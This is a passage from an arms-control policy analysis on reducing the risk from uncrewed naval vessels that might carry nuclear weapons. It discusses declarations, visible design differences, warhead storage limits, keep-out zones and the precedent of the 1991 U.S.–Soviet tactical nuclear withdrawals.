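An adversary may not believe the declaration. In 2017 the United States flew B-1Bs near North Korea as a conventional show of force, more than 20 years after the aircraft lost its nuclear mission. North Korean state media called one of the flights a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". They may have been mistaken or wanted to make the Americans look reckless.

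China might refuse to declare its vehicles because an enemy's doubt about what they carry protects them. Two Chinese scholars quoted by Acton, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, say China did not set out to mix its nuclear and conventional missiles but is discovering that the mixture can be useful, since an enemy may hesitate to attack either kind. The United States would gain more than China from the declarations, because it would know better which Chinese forces it could attack without threatening the nuclear ones.

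### Differences that outsiders can see

Visible design features can support a country's declaration of which aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. Scappatura and Tanter (2024) used public photographs to sort the U.S. B-52 fleet into 46 aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons and 30 that cannot, relying on features that New START required. They had high confidence about all but one of the 76 aircraft. Two researchers without security clearances could therefore do much of the work an intelligence agency would need to do to check such a declaration.

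The feature is useful only if an aircraft that has lost its nuclear role cannot easily regain it. In June 2024 both chambers of Congress adopted amendments to make the 30 conventional B-52s nuclear-capable again. For an uncrewed ship, a launcher too short for a nuclear missile would therefore be better than a painted mark, and satellite images could show a shipyard rebuilding it.

Owners can also use pictures to calm a dispute. In 1978 the United States worried that MiG-23s in Cuba might be nuclear-capable. The following February, a Cuban military magazine published clear photographs, probably on Soviet instructions, and the CIA identified the aircraft as the conventional version. This took months, but the owner of a vessel near Bangor would have only days.

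Nobody can see a submerged vehicle's design clearly enough to rely on it. The owner could fit a device that broadcasts an agreed sound, but the sound would reveal the vehicle's presence and make it useless for spying, so navies would switch the device off on the missions that cause the most alarm.

Visible differences between conventional and nuclear vehicles would protect the conventional ones from mistaken attack, but would also help an enemy find and target the nuclear ones. Acton therefore suggests private talks about such differences, perhaps alongside limits on the weapons that threaten nuclear forces.

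### Keeping warheads away from the platforms

States could also restrict where warheads are kept rather than restrict the platforms. Podvig's *Verifying the Absence of Nuclear Weapons in a Field Exercise* develops a plan for the United States and Russia to move all their shorter-range nuclear weapons away from the bases of the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them. Gottemoeller and the Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov had earlier proposed similar ideas. In 2021, Russia had about 2,000 of these weapons and the United States had about 230, about 100 of them in Europe.

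Under the plan, Russia would move its weapons from about 35 stores near bases to 12 national sites, and the United States would move its weapons home or to central stores in Europe. Inspectors would visit the emptied stores, as the teams practised doing at Menzingen.

Podvig expects satellites to detect cheating, because removing all the weapons from a storage site would require several vehicles or aircraft and a security convoy. This argument is weaker for uncrewed vessels, since a state could arm one with a single truckload. Russia's nuclear custodians can also keep weapons outside storage for days and perhaps weeks, long enough to load a ship without returning to a known site.

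This rule would effectively ban uncrewed vessels from nuclear patrols in peacetime. If both sides kept to it, the Navy could assume that an unknown vessel near Bangor was almost certainly not carrying a nuclear weapon, unless there were signs that warheads had left storage. In a crisis, those signs might cause panic. Each government would see the other moving warheads and feel pressure to move its own out of a few well-known storage sites before an attack could destroy them.

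Russia and the United States would give up the ability to use these weapons quickly. Russia would give up less than its larger arsenal suggests, because it says its own are all in central storage already. However, it counts stores near bases as central. Poseidon would be harder to include if Russia intends to keep some at sea.

### Notices, keep-out zones and rules for encounters

Rules about behaviour would help most with the vessel near Bangor, because the Navy could apply them without knowing what it carried. CNAS suggests zones that armed uncrewed systems must not enter, radio frequencies for contacting them, and a signal that their owner has lost control. If the two countries had agreed to keep such vessels at least 100 kilometres from missile-submarine bases, one at 40 kilometres would be a violation whether it carried a nuclear warhead or a torpedo. A zone that also covered unarmed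 vessels would avoid arguments about whether this one was armed. The vessel's owner could report a fault before the Navy decided it was an attack.

Other states can check where a vessel is and how it behaves if they can find it. A quiet vehicle might enter a zone many times without anyone noticing, and if it were caught, its owner could falsely claim to have lost control of it. That claim would soon stop being believable if the owner kept making it about incidents near the same base.

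The 1972 U.S.–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is a good precedent. It reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the two navies, though Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in 1988. Limits on weapons can also make a clash less deadly. When Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in 2020, they used fists and clubs, perhaps because earlier agreements had restricted firearms there.

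Keep-out zones along both countries' coasts would restrict the United States more than China, because U.S. forces operate much more often near China than Chinese forces do near the United States. American officials would also resist any zone if agreeing to it seemed to accept Chinese claims over international waters. Small zones around submarine bases would be easier to agree on than a ban across the South China Sea.

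CNAS proposes building on existing U.S.–China safety agreements and the multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, but acknowledges that governments might set the new rules aside in a full crisis. China tends to prefer multilateral arrangements and to believe that trust must come before verification rather than result from it. In May 2026 the United States offered multilateral talks on transparency and risk reduction, but the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* reports that China and Russia pressed for a successor to New START and that the conference ended without consensus.

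### The 1991 withdrawals

In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union announced withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons from ships without first negotiating a treaty. Bush announced the American withdrawals, along with other cuts, on September 27, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The United States finished its naval withdrawals by July 1992. The START treaty, by contrast, had taken nine years to negotiate.

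The initiatives moved quickly because both leaders wanted the same result. The Soviet Union was breaking up, so securing its scattered weapons was urgent, and the U.S. Navy had little use for most of the weapons it was giving up. Neither side had to agree on inspections or reveal which ships had been armed. Bush could remove the weapons from whole categories of ship while the Navy still refused to discuss individual ones, so a similar statement about uncrewed ships would not have to end that policy.

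Gottemoeller calls the initiatives a "success, albeit imperfect". Their main flaw is that nobody can be sure how far Russia complied. In 2015 Russia said that all its shorter-range nuclear weapons were in central storage. Five years later Acton described its navy as deploying both nuclear and conventional cruise missiles on attack submarines. Both statements could be true if the submarines have a nuclear role while their warheads stay ashore, but outsiders cannot tell without inspections. The promises were also easy to reverse, as the planned U.S. nuclear cruise missile shows.

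Parallel announcements could work for uncrewed vessels between the United States and China, since neither has declared a nuclear-armed one that it would have to withdraw. The United States would lose little militarily by going first, and CNAS recommends starting with a unilateral declaration if China will not negotiate. Russia's position differs from 1991 because Poseidon is a new weapon that it has spent years developing. Other countries would have little reason to trust a promise to withdraw it unless they could at least count the vehicles and the submarines that carry them. They can count those submarines in port using satellites, as Morić and Korda propose for other strategic forces, but Russia would have to display the Poseidons themselves.
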